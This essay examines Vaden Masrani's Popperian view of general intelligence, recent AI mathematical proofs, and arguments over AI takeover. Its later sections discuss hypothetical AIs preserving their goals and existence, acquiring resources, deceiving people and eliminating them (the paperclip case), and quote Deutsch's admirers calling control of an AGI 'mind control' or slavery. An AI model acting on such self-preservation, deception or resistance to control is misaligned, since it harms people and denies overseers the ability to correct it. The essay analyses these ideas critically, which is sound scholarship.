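# Vaden Masrani on general intelligence as knowledge creation, and on AI doom

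## Who is Vaden Masrani, and what is a universal explainer?

Vaden Masrani is a machine-learning researcher in Vancouver, Canada, a podcaster, and a critic of the claim that superintelligent AI threatens to wipe out humanity. His criticism draws on the view that a generally intelligent being is one that can create new explanations. An explanation here is an account of why something is so, as distinct from a record of past observations or a prediction of future ones. The view comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) and the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing. Deutsch calls such a being a *universal explainer*, meaning a system that can create and understand any explanation that anything could understand, given enough time and memory.

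Masrani trained in the methods he now criticises. A résumé by Masrani (2026) lists a doctorate from the University of British Columbia, finished in 2023, on approximating probability calculations that are too hard to do exactly. It then lists a research post at Huawei's Canadian arm working on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. His doctoral lab was Bayesian, meaning that it treated learning as revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and he read Popper in the evenings. In 2020 he and Ben Chugg, an old friend from Calgary who went on to a doctorate in statistics, started the podcast *Increments*, in which Chugg and Masrani (2020) promise to argue "about everything except machine learning and statistics". That same year Masrani (2020), in *Against longtermism*, attacked the thesis that effects on the far future should dominate moral decisions, arguing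 that anyone can use its reasoning to defund any charity by adjusting the numbers. In a later essay, which Chugg and Masrani list in their show notes, he argues that Cox's theorem binds only those who choose to accept its premises. Bayesians use the theorem to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

His views on AI are mostly spoken, and mostly in Chugg's company. The main occasions are these:

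- Episode 49 of *Increments*, a discussion with the AI safety researcher Rosie Campbell, which came out before the debates below.
- Two debates with Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who expects AI to end badly for humanity. The first, Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful* (2024), appeared on 8 November 2024 and spent nearly three hours on the theory of knowledge. The second turned to superintelligence.
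- Episode 90, *Disbelieving AI 2027*, in which the hosts answer a piece by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress.
- A conversation with the journalist Robert Wright about Wright's book *The God Test*, which the three recorded on 28 April 2026. Wright (2026), in *AI, Evolution, and The God Test*, gives among its topics whether language models have decoded the meaning in language.

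### Conjecture, criticism and "hard to vary"

Popper held that people gain knowledge by guessing and then looking for what is wrong with the guess. Scientists do much of this looking through experiments. A theory rules out certain outcomes, and if one of them happens, the theory is false. A theory that survives is still a guess, because in Popper's view no number of observations can make it certain, or even probable. In *Is P(doom) meaningful*, Chugg compared the process to a child learning to ride a bicycle by trial and error, and Masrani stressed that people have to search actively for contrary evidence. Masrani said that once there is enough evidence against a hypothesis, he drops it altogether, whereas Shapira would only lower its probability.

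Masrani's case against probability as the goal of science uses Popper's notion of *content*. The content of a statement is the set of everything that follows from it logically. "It is Monday and it is raining" implies all that "it is Monday" implies, and more besides, but it cannot be more probable. For any statements A and B:

Content(A and B) ⊇ Content(A), while P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A tautology has probability 1 but no content. On Masrani's account, Einstein's theory has more content than Newton's because one can derive Newton's from it. Scientists want content, he argues, so they want improbable theories, "which means that Bayesianism is wrong". That last inference is too quick. The inequality concerns how probable a theory is on given evidence, and Bayesians have their own reason to like bold theories. If a theory entails some prediction E, then observing E multiplies the theory's probability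 by 1/P(E), so the least expected predictions raise it most when they are confirmed. Masrani's argument does establish that high probability alone cannot be the aim of inquiry.

Improbability alone cannot be the aim either, since a storyteller can always make a story less probable by adding details. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch therefore says that a good explanation must be *hard to vary*, meaning that nobody can change its details without ruining the explanation. His example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades abducts Persephone to the underworld, and a bargain obliges her to return to him for part of every year. While she is gone, her mother Demeter, goddess of the harvest, grieves and lets the earth go cold. This would account for a yearly winter, but so would a version in which Persephone escapes and takes revenge on Hades every year, or one with different gods.

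Astronomy explains the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis. The axis keeps pointing the same way as the planet circles the Sun, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half the year. There would be no seasons without the tilt, and the two hemispheres must have opposite seasons because of it. A Greek who learned that Australia is warm in January could easily have changed the myth to fit, but an astronomer who learned that it was cold there would have had to give up the theory.

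Masrani told Shapira a version of this about sunrise, with a happy god and a spinning globe as the rival explanations, but he qualified the criterion. He said that being hard to vary is a matter of degree, and that it is a heuristic that accompanies Popper's account, not its foundation. He called it "rather useless as a critique of other people's theories", because astrologers will not listen, but "a great internal critique" of one's own. He did not quite keep to this, since in the same answer he called other people's talk of superintelligence easy to vary.

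Shapira also asked whether the Greek's story would become hard to vary if an ancient text fixed fifty details of the sun god's chariot and sandals, and the Greek refused to change any of them. Chugg replied that the chariot story has little content beyond the sunrise, while the theory of a spinning, orbiting Earth has consequences for the seasons and much more, all of which people can check. That seems right, and it suggests that an explanation's content matters more than whether it is hard to vary.

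### Deutsch's argument that people are universal

Popper explained how knowledge grows, but not what kind of thing can create it. Deutsch answers that question with an argument from computation, and Masrani told Shapira that this part comes entirely from Deutsch, not Popper.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked why AIs should turn out no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch starts from the universal computer, which can run any program another computer can run, given enough memory and time. He has long argued that such a machine can also simulate any physical process. Since a brain is a physical object, some program would do whatever a brain does, and Deutsch includes art, falling in love and being good or evil.

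Deutsch argues that love and mathematical insight don't need special brain tissue. He imagines a person who lacks the relevant part of the brain. That part interacts with neighbouring parts only through electrical signals and changes in chemical concentrations, so a device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could replace it, and the person would then be able to love.

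The same reasoning applies to people. A brain is a universal computer, so hardware limits a person only in speed and memory, and people could extend both with whatever technology a faster mind was using. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks there may be ideas as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch disagrees, arguing that people can in principle understand any explanation. If he is right, all minds that can explain at all could come to understand the same things, and they differ only in speed, memory and what they happen to know. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a person in every sense that matters. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. He adds that this would be highly immoral, because it would put a person inside deficient hardware.

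Nobody knows how to write the program. When Shapira asked where Popperians get their hypotheses, Masrani said he had no idea and that "answering that question is equivalent to solving AGI".

### From universal computation to universal explanation

Anyone who thinks that the brain is physical and that physics is computable will accept the first half of this. The step from running programs to understanding explanations is harder to justify. A laptop is a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, but it understands nothing. Whatever makes a person an explainer must therefore lie in the software, and universal hardware doesn't guarantee universal software. Someone with pencil, paper and a few million years could work through an alien physicist's program line by line and get the alien's answers, but might have no idea what those answers meant.

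Deutsch knows that the software half needs its own argument, and the one he gave Patel is again about explanation. He concedes that no experiment could refute his claim, but argues that a limit on understanding would itself need explaining. Mathematicians have a proof that explains why some propositions are undecidable. Nobody has a comparable explanation for why some ideas would be forever closed to humans, and "perhaps we are ants to them" could be used to support any invented limit equally well. *The Beginning of Infinity* goes further and treats the idea of a realm beyond human explanation as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

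This is a good reason not to believe in any particular limit, but a weaker reason to believe that there are none. An ape cannot do quantum mechanics, even though it has no theory of why it can't. Deutsch would presumably answer that an ape has no theories of anything, and that a creature able to explain at all has crossed the only threshold there is. Computers do have such a threshold. Turing showed that a very simple machine can compute whatever a more elaborate one of its kind can, so extra machinery can make a computer faster but can't expand what it is able to compute. Nobody has proved the equivalent for explanation, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a formal definition of explanation.

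Masrani doubts that there will ever be a formal definition of explanation. Shapira proposed treating an explanation as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Masrani objected that different phenomena call for different modes of explanation, so "you can't just approximate them all with a Turing machine". Taken literally, this contradicts Deutsch, because if brains produce explanations and computers can simulate brains, then some Turing machine produces explanations. Masrani probably meant that no method fixed in advance will find or evaluate every good explanation, since he compared explanation to mathematics, where people keep having to invent new kinds of proof. This milder claim is plausible, but it rules out the most obvious way to prove that human explanation is universal.

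### Differences between people, and a cat at a door

By Patel's figures, between 21% and 24% of American adults fall in the lowest band of a national literacy survey and cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that brain damage can put such things out of reach, but that hardware cannot explain the difficulty in a group this large. He compared these adults to his colleague Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Deutsch's own relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He said that people who cannot read the licence in effect belong to another culture, and would have to learn a great deal of this one first.

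Patel then brought up identical twins adopted by different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as the same person's scores on two different days. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere, and that the real cause might be some unidentified trait that adoptive parents respond to without noticing, perhaps in how they treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half.

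By Deutsch's own standard this is a poor explanation, because one can adjust an unknown trait to fit any correlation. He also did not need it. He had already allowed that software can be genetic without being unchangeable, and inborn differences of that kind are compatible with his theory. Twin studies measure how people do on a test today, whereas universality concerns what they could learn with unlimited time, memory and motivation. But with that defence, hardly any failure to learn could count against the theory, since one can always blame a lack of interest, missing background or an injury.

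Another doubt is whether generality is all or nothing. Patel described a cat that climbs on a countertop and jumps onto a door handle, never having seen another cat do it. That looks like a conjecture followed by a test. If a cat can be a little creative, human creativity may also have a limit, just a higher one. Deutsch answered that genes can hold very sophisticated programs. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest meets a pattern of trees that no wolf has met before, and copes because its inherited program turns new input into suitable behaviour. Another wolf in the same place would do the same. But dogs stuck in a bush just shake themselves, because they have no notion of making things worse for a moment in order to get out. No animal tells stories, which Deutsch counts as the same kind of activity as forming explanations.

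Patel found it hard to imagine which ancestral cats had needed to know about metal handles. Deutsch suggested that undergrowth had posed a similar problem. The exchange stops there, but clever behaviour in a strange setting does not by itself show whether the animal invented something or ran a very good program. To tell, an observer would have to know what the program already contained. The same difficulty arises with language models.

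### Two meanings of "AGI"

Most AI companies and forecasters define AGI by performance. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and others set a threshold, such as nine-tenths of office jobs. These definitions allow for degrees and can be checked against the labour market.

For Deutsch, an AGI is a program that is a universal explainer, and a program either is one or isn't. A machine that did almost every existing job without creating an explanation would pass the performance test but would not be an AGI by his standard. A newborn universal explainer in a computer would be one, even if it couldn't do any job. The adults in Patel's literacy survey are already universal explainers. When Patel asked about a neural network that might make a trillion dollars on the stock market, Deutsch attributed most economic value to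 new ideas, such as the thought that people would want a smartphone, and said, "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could."

So a forecast of AGI in one sense is of little use for predicting AGI in the other. In *Is P(doom) meaningful*, Shapira mentioned a forecasting site that put AGI at around 2032. Masrani set the date aside, because "you can define superintelligence in a thousand different ways", and asked what probability the forecasters gave to the catastrophe.

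## Do current language models create knowledge in Masrani's sense?

Masrani appears to think that current language models do not create knowledge in his sense. In November 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release, he told Shapira that explaining where hypotheses come from would amount to solving AGI, so he evidently did not think ChatGPT had solved the problem. In episode 49, he and Chugg had earlier discussed with Rosie Campbell whether deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could lead to AGI, and how anyone could test a machine for creativity.

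In episode 90, *Disbelieving AI 2027*, which followed the second debate with Shapira, the hosts asked whether developers are running out of good text to train on. They link to an estimate that this will happen in 2027 or 2028, and to a *Nature* paper which, in their words, shows that "you can't use synthetic data to train bigger models". Synthetic data is material that models have produced. In April 2026, they discussed with Wright whether language models had decoded the meaning in language, and whether AI is best viewed as a tool or as a superintelligence. The hosts mention no change of mind in their summaries of these episodes. But they talked to Wright three weeks before the first of the mathematical results below, so none of those results could have affected the conversation.

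Masrani had earlier leaned towards the tool in the choice between tool and superintelligence. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* prints part of an *Increments* discussion with the blog's author, who had recently stopped believing in AI doom. In that discussion, Masrani argued that the great leap came when people got computers, and that the step from a person with a supercomputer to an AGI would be small by comparison. Chugg disagreed because "Most creative thinking still happens in our own heads" and the computer was "still a minimal aid" to people doing creative work.

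A test of whether language models have started to create knowledge runs into the same problem as Patel's cat. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that a clever remark from a program doesn't show that the program is creative until we know who composed it. If the programmer wrote a joke in advance, the creativity was the programmer's. A language model's joke might have been somewhere in its training data, which is far too large for anyone to read, so an original stand-up routine would be a hard test to judge. Famous unsolved problems are better tests, because if experts have failed to solve one for decades, the solution was almost certainly not in the data.

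### Fitting a function to data

The argument that language models cannot pass such a test starts from how developers train them. A model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, together called θ. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training adjusts θ to minimise the *loss*:

L(θ) = − average of log p_θ(next word | words so far)

The loss is averaged over an enormous body of text, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match what people wrote. But a new explanation is one that nobody has written yet, so a perfect predictor of physics papers from before 1905 would have given special relativity a very low probability. The argument fits well with Masrani's view that scientists want improbable theories, since this training favours probable text.

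Optimists often reply with the theorem that neural networks are *universal function approximators*. For any reasonable function, some network approximates it as closely as one likes, so if the brain computes a function, some network can do what a brain does. Chugg, whom Deep Dish quotes, accepts the theorem but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from it. The network may have to be exponentially large, and the theorem guarantees only that it exists. Finding it depends on the training data, the network's architecture and the method of adjusting it, which Chugg calls "the grimy details".

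Chugg is right about the theorem. But if what a network can do depends on the details, then nobody can rule out creativity just by observing that a model fits a function to data. His point also raises a difficulty for Deutsch, whose argument about brains likewise shows that a suitable program exists without showing how to find it.

The way language models work gives several reasons to doubt that predicting text limits them to what the text contains. One is that a model applies its learned function repeatedly. The rule table of a universal Turing machine fits on a postcard, and a small network could learn it from examples. The machine's power comes from applying the table repeatedly to its own output. Current reasoning models do something similar when they write out a long chain of thought, with each step becoming input for the next. A chain of likely steps can also reach a very unlikely result.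 A thousand steps with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶.

Developers also no longer train models by prediction alone. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and its developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. Some of Deep Dish's readers argued that enough reinforcement learning would select for creativity, much as evolution did in humans. The blog's author doubted this, writing that AlphaZero could learn Go by playing itself a billion times and scoring every game, but "Almost nothing in real life looks like this!" The author expected a "spiky" collection of excellent tools for well-specified jobs. At the time, AI agents had trouble ordering a burrito and could do hour-long tasks about half the time.

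This objection is serious, but it has little to do with data. AlphaZero learned Go from games it played against itself, so its knowledge of the game was not in any human record. It did need a clear way to tell winning from losing.

### Guessing and checking

A program that generates candidates and throws out the failures looks a lot like Popper's conjecture and criticism. Popper thought an amoeba and Einstein both learn by trial and error, the main difference being that Einstein deliberately looks for his own mistakes.

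Checking also matters for the hosts' worry about synthetic data. A model that trains on its own unchecked output will learn its own mistakes. But if a checker first removes the wrong answers, the remaining ones can be better than the model's usual output, and training on them can improve the model. In mathematics, for example, a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean.

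A Popperian can object that people built the checker. For Popperians, criticism includes questioning the problem and the standards for solving it, and Masrani doubts that any method fixed in advance could evaluate every good explanation. On this view, the machine only makes the guesses, and people did the hardest part of the criticism long before. That is a fair description of AlphaZero, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because human mathematicians also inherit their standards of proof, and nobody thinks this makes their theorems uncreative. It seems more useful to look at where the guesses come from and whether the system can find its own errors along the way.

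### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. If neighbouring points are spaced one unit apart, nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. A row of n points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n when n is large.

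Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edges has 12 partners at distance 5, reached by moving 5 along one axis or 3 along one and 4 along the other. Dividing all lengths by 5 turns these into unit distances. With better choices of distance, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that nobody could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

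The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for infinitely many n and a fixed δ above zero. Erdős's grid consists of the *Gaussian integers*, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces them with the integers of larger number systems called number fields. The *degree* of a field is roughly how many independent coordinates its numbers have, and the Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2.

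In a field of degree 2f, suitably scaled integers form a lattice in f complex dimensions. Flattening a chunk of this lattice onto the plane gives n points, where n ≤ A^f, and at least ½B^f pairs at unit distance. If A and B stay fixed as f grows, and B is greater than A, then:

number of pairs ≥ ½ n^(log B / log A)

The exponent is a constant above 1, which Erdős thought impossible. The difficulty is keeping A and B fixed, because the integers of larger fields usually lie further apart. But Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that this doesn't happen in some infinite towers of fields. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

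*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues who checked and simplified the proof, gives the fullest account of how much of this was new. The towers were well known, and others had already used them to construct codes and sphere packings. The trick for finding many numbers of length 1 also had a close precedent. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow without limit in this problem, since any single field gives only the kind of slight gain that Erdős had.

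The experts disagreed about how creative this was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, thought the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking. Another of the nine, Arul Shankar, credited current models with "original ingenious ideas".

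Tim Gowers, also among the nine, tried to make the question more precise by asking how many hints an expert would have needed. His list for this proof starts with "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". He suspected that the full list would be fairly short, and was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Thomas Bloom noted that a human would have had to try seriously to disprove the accepted view, believe that number fields were worth the effort, and know enough about them to finish. Bloom, and perhaps Alon and colleagues as a group, thought the model's advantage was patience combined with very wide technical knowledge.

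The data contained the pieces of the disproof but not the answer. The same is true of many human discoveries, including general relativity, which Einstein formulated using geometry that Riemann and others had already developed. The disproof also looks like conjecture and criticism. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had not set it up to search through proof strategies. Its chain of thought includes the idea that the enormous degree of some algebraic constructions might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". This guess went against the prevailing view, and the model then worked it out in enough detail for others to check.

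Deutsch's only known reaction is the reply "Amazing" to an online post by Gowers saying that AI had solved a major open problem. Shapira came across the reply during a livestream on 22 May, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*. Shapira had separately asked Deutsch whether the proof was new knowledge, and someone else had asked Deutsch whether the result changed his view of AI models. Shapira said Deutsch had answered neither question. The reply praises the result, but it would be a mistake to read it as a concession.

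### A new code, and a proof that nobody can read

Gowers also predicted that AI would soon solve problems that mathematicians could not dismiss as easier than expected. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture concerns equations such as x − y = b, which each fix the difference between two unknowns in arithmetic modulo a prime. It says that even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that seem intractable.

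Proofs in this area depend on codes, which are ways of writing out a claimed solution at great length so that a checker who reads only a few random places will probably notice if it is false. Earlier attempts on the conjecture used two standard codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that the AI discovered a new tree-based code that gets around the limitations of both. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, said in his October post *The Mathocalypse* that the proof contains a completely new construction.

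This is much harder to describe as a remix. In May, Scientific American wrote that groundbreaking new ideas were beyond current language models, and five months later that claim looks out of date. Moshkovitz describes the new code as "Hadamard with a noise test", so it recognisably builds on earlier work, but so do most human inventions.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, he guided the search from a simpler setting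 towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is greater than the unit distance disproof, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can create alone because Alpöge guided the search.

The proof is also very strange, because Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code without an ordinary paper. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code and confirmed that every step was valid. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", a description Romero (2026) repeats in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

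### Is a proof an explanation?

Deutsch's defenders can use that, since even Romero concedes that people now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing the "hows" or "whys". They can reply that the proof is like an oracle that gives correct answers without explaining them. The unit distance disproof is different, because the nine mathematicians understood it and could explain that Erdős was wrong because fields of growing degree have symmetries that his grid lacks. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether people now understand discrete geometry better, but he also credited people with improving and digesting the proof.

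Unreadable proofs may also be a temporary problem. The startup Physical Superintelligence used a Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had co-authored in 2009. By the time Aaronson wrote about it in November, four computer scientists had produced what he called a "beautiful-looking exposition".

A Deutschian could reply that even a clear proof explains only mathematics, and that no model has explained anything new about the physical world. This reply works better for Deutsch than for Masrani, whose own example of what a fixed method cannot do was inventing new kinds of proof. A new code that made progress possible on a problem where the old ones had failed ought therefore to count as some evidence that models create knowledge in his sense.

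The other good reply is that people chose the problems. OpenAI ends its announcement of the unit distance result by agreeing that "People choose the problems that matter". This alone proves little, since doctoral students create knowledge even though their supervisors often choose their problems. But for a Popperian, inquiry begins when someone notices a problem, and the models in the cases above started from problems that people had stated years before. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions, though he treats that as separate from solving them.

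Outside mathematics the record is more mixed. In an earlier study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, agents did worse the more closely a task resembled messy real-life work, though Deep Dish's discussion of the study adds that they were getting better at messy tasks too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. We would expect roughly this pattern if the models are good at conjecture but still depend on others for much of the criticism.

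So the Deutschian reply still holds for now, but only as the narrower claim that current models do not find new problems about the world and explain them. One clear counterexample would refute it. A good candidate would be a new explanation of sleep, since nobody really knows why people sleep, as Masrani pointed out in the discussion that Deep Dish excerpts. A model would have to notice, without anyone steering it, something about sleep that existing theories fail to explain. It would then have to propose a new theory that is hard to vary and derive a surprising prediction that later experiments confirmed. People could run the experiments, as they do for theoretical physicists.

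## Why does Masrani doubt that AI will take over, and do the reasons hold?

If current models cannot notice and explain new problems about the world, they are not generally intelligent in Masrani's sense, which gives him one reason to doubt that they will take over. But most people who fear a takeover are thinking of later systems. Their argument has four premises:

- Developers will build AI that is far more capable than people, including at planning and at inventing technology.
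- An AI of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the *orthogonality thesis*.
- Agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*.
- Nobody has a reliable way to set an AI's goals.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, and they use land and metal that could go into paperclips, so if it were capable enough, it would get rid of them, even though it doesn't hate them. The orthogonality thesis is only that such an AI is possible. To conclude that disaster is likely, one also has to believe that developers can't choose which goals their systems end up with.

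### The second debate with Shapira

Masrani and Chugg argued about this with Shapira in their second debate, which came out on 19 November 2024. According to the running order in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*, the case for doom took about the first fifteen minutes. The three then briefly discussed how powerful intelligence could be, before spending fifty minutes on knowledge creation, creativity and whether stand-up comedy would be a good test for AI. They spent six minutes on instrumental convergence and AI goals, and eight on "Intelligence vs. Morality".

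These notes list the topics discussed but don't give either person's position. The time spent on each topic suggests that the main dispute was over whether AI will become far more capable than people, which fits Masrani's other remarks. If general intelligence requires a program that creates explanations, and nobody knows how to write one, then a bigger language model is not an early version of the AI Shapira fears.

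Shapira means something else by intelligence. According to a listener who wrote in to the show, he thinks a dangerous AI would be an excellent "goal-to-action mapper", a system that takes a goal and finds the actions that achieve it. On that definition the orthogonality thesis is almost trivially true, because one can feed any goal into the mapper. But if intelligence is the ability to create explanations, including explanations of what is worth wanting, it is less obvious that a mind could be brilliant and still keep a stupid goal.

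### An AI that wants paperclips

People who follow Deutsch turn this into a dilemma about whether the paperclip AI can question its goal. If it can't, then it can't examine some ideas, so it is not a universal explainer, and people can outthink it. If it can, then it can criticize that goal like any other idea, and an AI clever enough to conquer the world should also see that filling the world with paperclips is pointless.

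An AI that can't question its goal can still be very good at finding ways to achieve it, and what matters in a conflict is how well each side can do that. No chess program can ask whether winning at chess is worthwhile, but that has never helped anyone to beat one. A Deutschian can answer that chess has fixed rules, whereas people in a real conflict can invent something their opponent has no concept for. That is a good answer if the opponent can only do things like chess, but it is less reassuring about systems that have already come up with new constructions in mathematics, since nobody had to establish first whether those systems could question their goals.

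The word "question" is also ambiguous, since questioning a goal can mean considering arguments against it or actually changing it. A mother can understand the evolutionary explanation of why she loves her own child more than other people's, and can follow a philosopher's argument that all children matter equally, but she will probably go on loving her child more. In the same way, an AI might write an excellent essay on the futility of paperclips, and understand all of it, without wanting any fewer of them. Bostrom adds a reason for the AI to resist losing interest in paperclips, since it would then make fewer of them, which is bad by its current standard.

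So an AI could be a universal explainer and still keep its goal. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, points out that the AI of the standard doom story would know human moral philosophy better than any human does, so that it could deceive people, yet would never use this knowledge to question its directive to make paperclips. He grants that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. That seems about right, since a general mind would presumably have many ideas about what to do, some of them would conflict, and working out the conflicts could lead it to question any of its goals. Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous guest with whom Shapira discussed Deutsch's universality in 2026, was more confident that the paperclip scenario won't happen, because "it's boring". But boredom evolved in animals, and an AI would have it only if training happened to produce it.

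Even if an AI does revise its goals, the new ones may not be better. It might give up paperclips for some other project that has no place for people. An AI that its developers had managed to make kind could also reason its way out of kindness, so the ability to revise goals has the drawback of making an AI's behavior harder to predict.

Human history isn't very reassuring either. Wernher von Braun was a universal explainer, and he built rockets for Nazi Germany in a programme that worked concentration-camp prisoners to death. Deutsch would say that such regimes tend to lose because they suppress the criticism that discovery depends on, and Germany did drive out many of its best physicists. That theory is reasonable for societies over decades, but much weaker as a prediction about a single AI over a few months. People can hold a bad idea for half their lives, and a powerful AI that held one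 for a year could do a great deal of damage before it corrected itself.

### What the dilemma assumes about morality

The dilemma makes takeover unlikely only if moral truths exist and creative minds tend to discover them and act on them. Deutsch accepts much of this. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he treats morality as objective knowledge in which people make progress as they do in science, and he attributes all evils to a lack of knowledge. Several readers of The Deep Dish attacked this part of the case when its author stopped believing in doom. Their objections included that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is naive, and that the author's position on orthogonality was "not reassuring at all".

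Popper held the more modest view that people can criticise their moral standards and learn from mistakes in them, without ever having a test that shows which standards are right. This view leaves goals open to criticism, but it doesn't imply that every creative mind will end up with similar values. As a Popperian, Masrani presumably accepts at least this much. He doesn't commit to Deutsch's stronger view in his notes to the debates. Without that view, the dilemma gives some reason to hope that a creative AI would reconsider its goals, but no assurance that it would.

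One can also doubt the takeover argument without a theory of morality. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, thinks we can infer little from the orthogonality thesis about the systems developers will actually build. Developers usually shape a system's goals and its abilities together. A cleaning robot that smashes vases does its job badly, so its makers will keep working on it until it stops. I think this is a better objection than the dilemma, though it works best for faults that show up in testing.

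### Would it be wrong to control an AGI?

Deutsch also objects to controlling an AGI on moral grounds. He argues that if an AGI is a person, designing it so that it can never disagree with its owners is slavery. In his 2012 *Aeon* essay *Creative Blocks*, he wrote that the battle between good and evil ideas will go on whatever hardware the ideas run on, and that enslaving every intelligence that doesn't look like us would be a terrible way to fight it. Some of his admirers are blunter. One of them, in a passage that a reader sent to Haggstrom (2022), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, wants AGIs to have "full rights, freedoms, citizenship" and finds it appalling that researchers hope to give them "built-in mind control".

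This argument doesn't show that a free AGI would be safe, though it may be right about the ethics. It also isn't obvious that all shaping of values is slavery, since parents try hard to bring up kind children and nobody objects. And if it would be wrong to control an AGI and dangerous not to, the natural conclusion is that nobody should build one yet. Shapira, who belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, would welcome that conclusion.

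A Deutschian can answer that we already live among billions of creative people whose goals nobody controls. Parents raise them, teachers and friends argue with them, and the police deal with the few who turn violent. But these checks work partly because no person is much more powerful than everyone else put together. The Deep Dish's readers asked what we would do with a serial killer who thinks at light speed.

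### Speed and copies

Even if Deutsch is right that people can understand any idea a superior mind could have, such a mind could still be far faster and have far more memory. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI that is no deeper a thinker than a good human researcher but works 50 times as fast. In a year they do

10,000 × 50 = 500,000 researcher-years of thinking.

Each copy does a year's thinking in about a week. People might be able to understand everything the copies came up with, but in a conflict they might not have enough time to do so.

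*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the objection that no number of copies could become smarter than all of humanity combined. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, so the 500,000 researcher-years would be only about 6% of humanity's total. But fewer than 200,000 such copies would match that total, and they could all work on the same project. Popperians have a better objection, which is that science depends on people with different ideas finding each other's mistakes, and 10,000 copies of one mind are likely to miss the same things. Developers could partly get round this by training the copies differently.

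Another reply is that knowledge about the world needs experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make cells divide faster. Let *e* be the share of a project's time that goes on experiments nobody can hurry. If the rest goes 50 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*)/50).

If experiments take up half of a project's time, much faster thinking makes the project go only about twice as fast. If they take up a tenth, the project goes about eight and a half times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking could not make it go more than ten times as fast. This is a serious limit in medicine, where a trial can last for years. Many fast thinkers could loosen the limit by choosing experiments more carefully and running more of them at once. The limit hardly applies to software, where an experiment often means running a program and checking the result.

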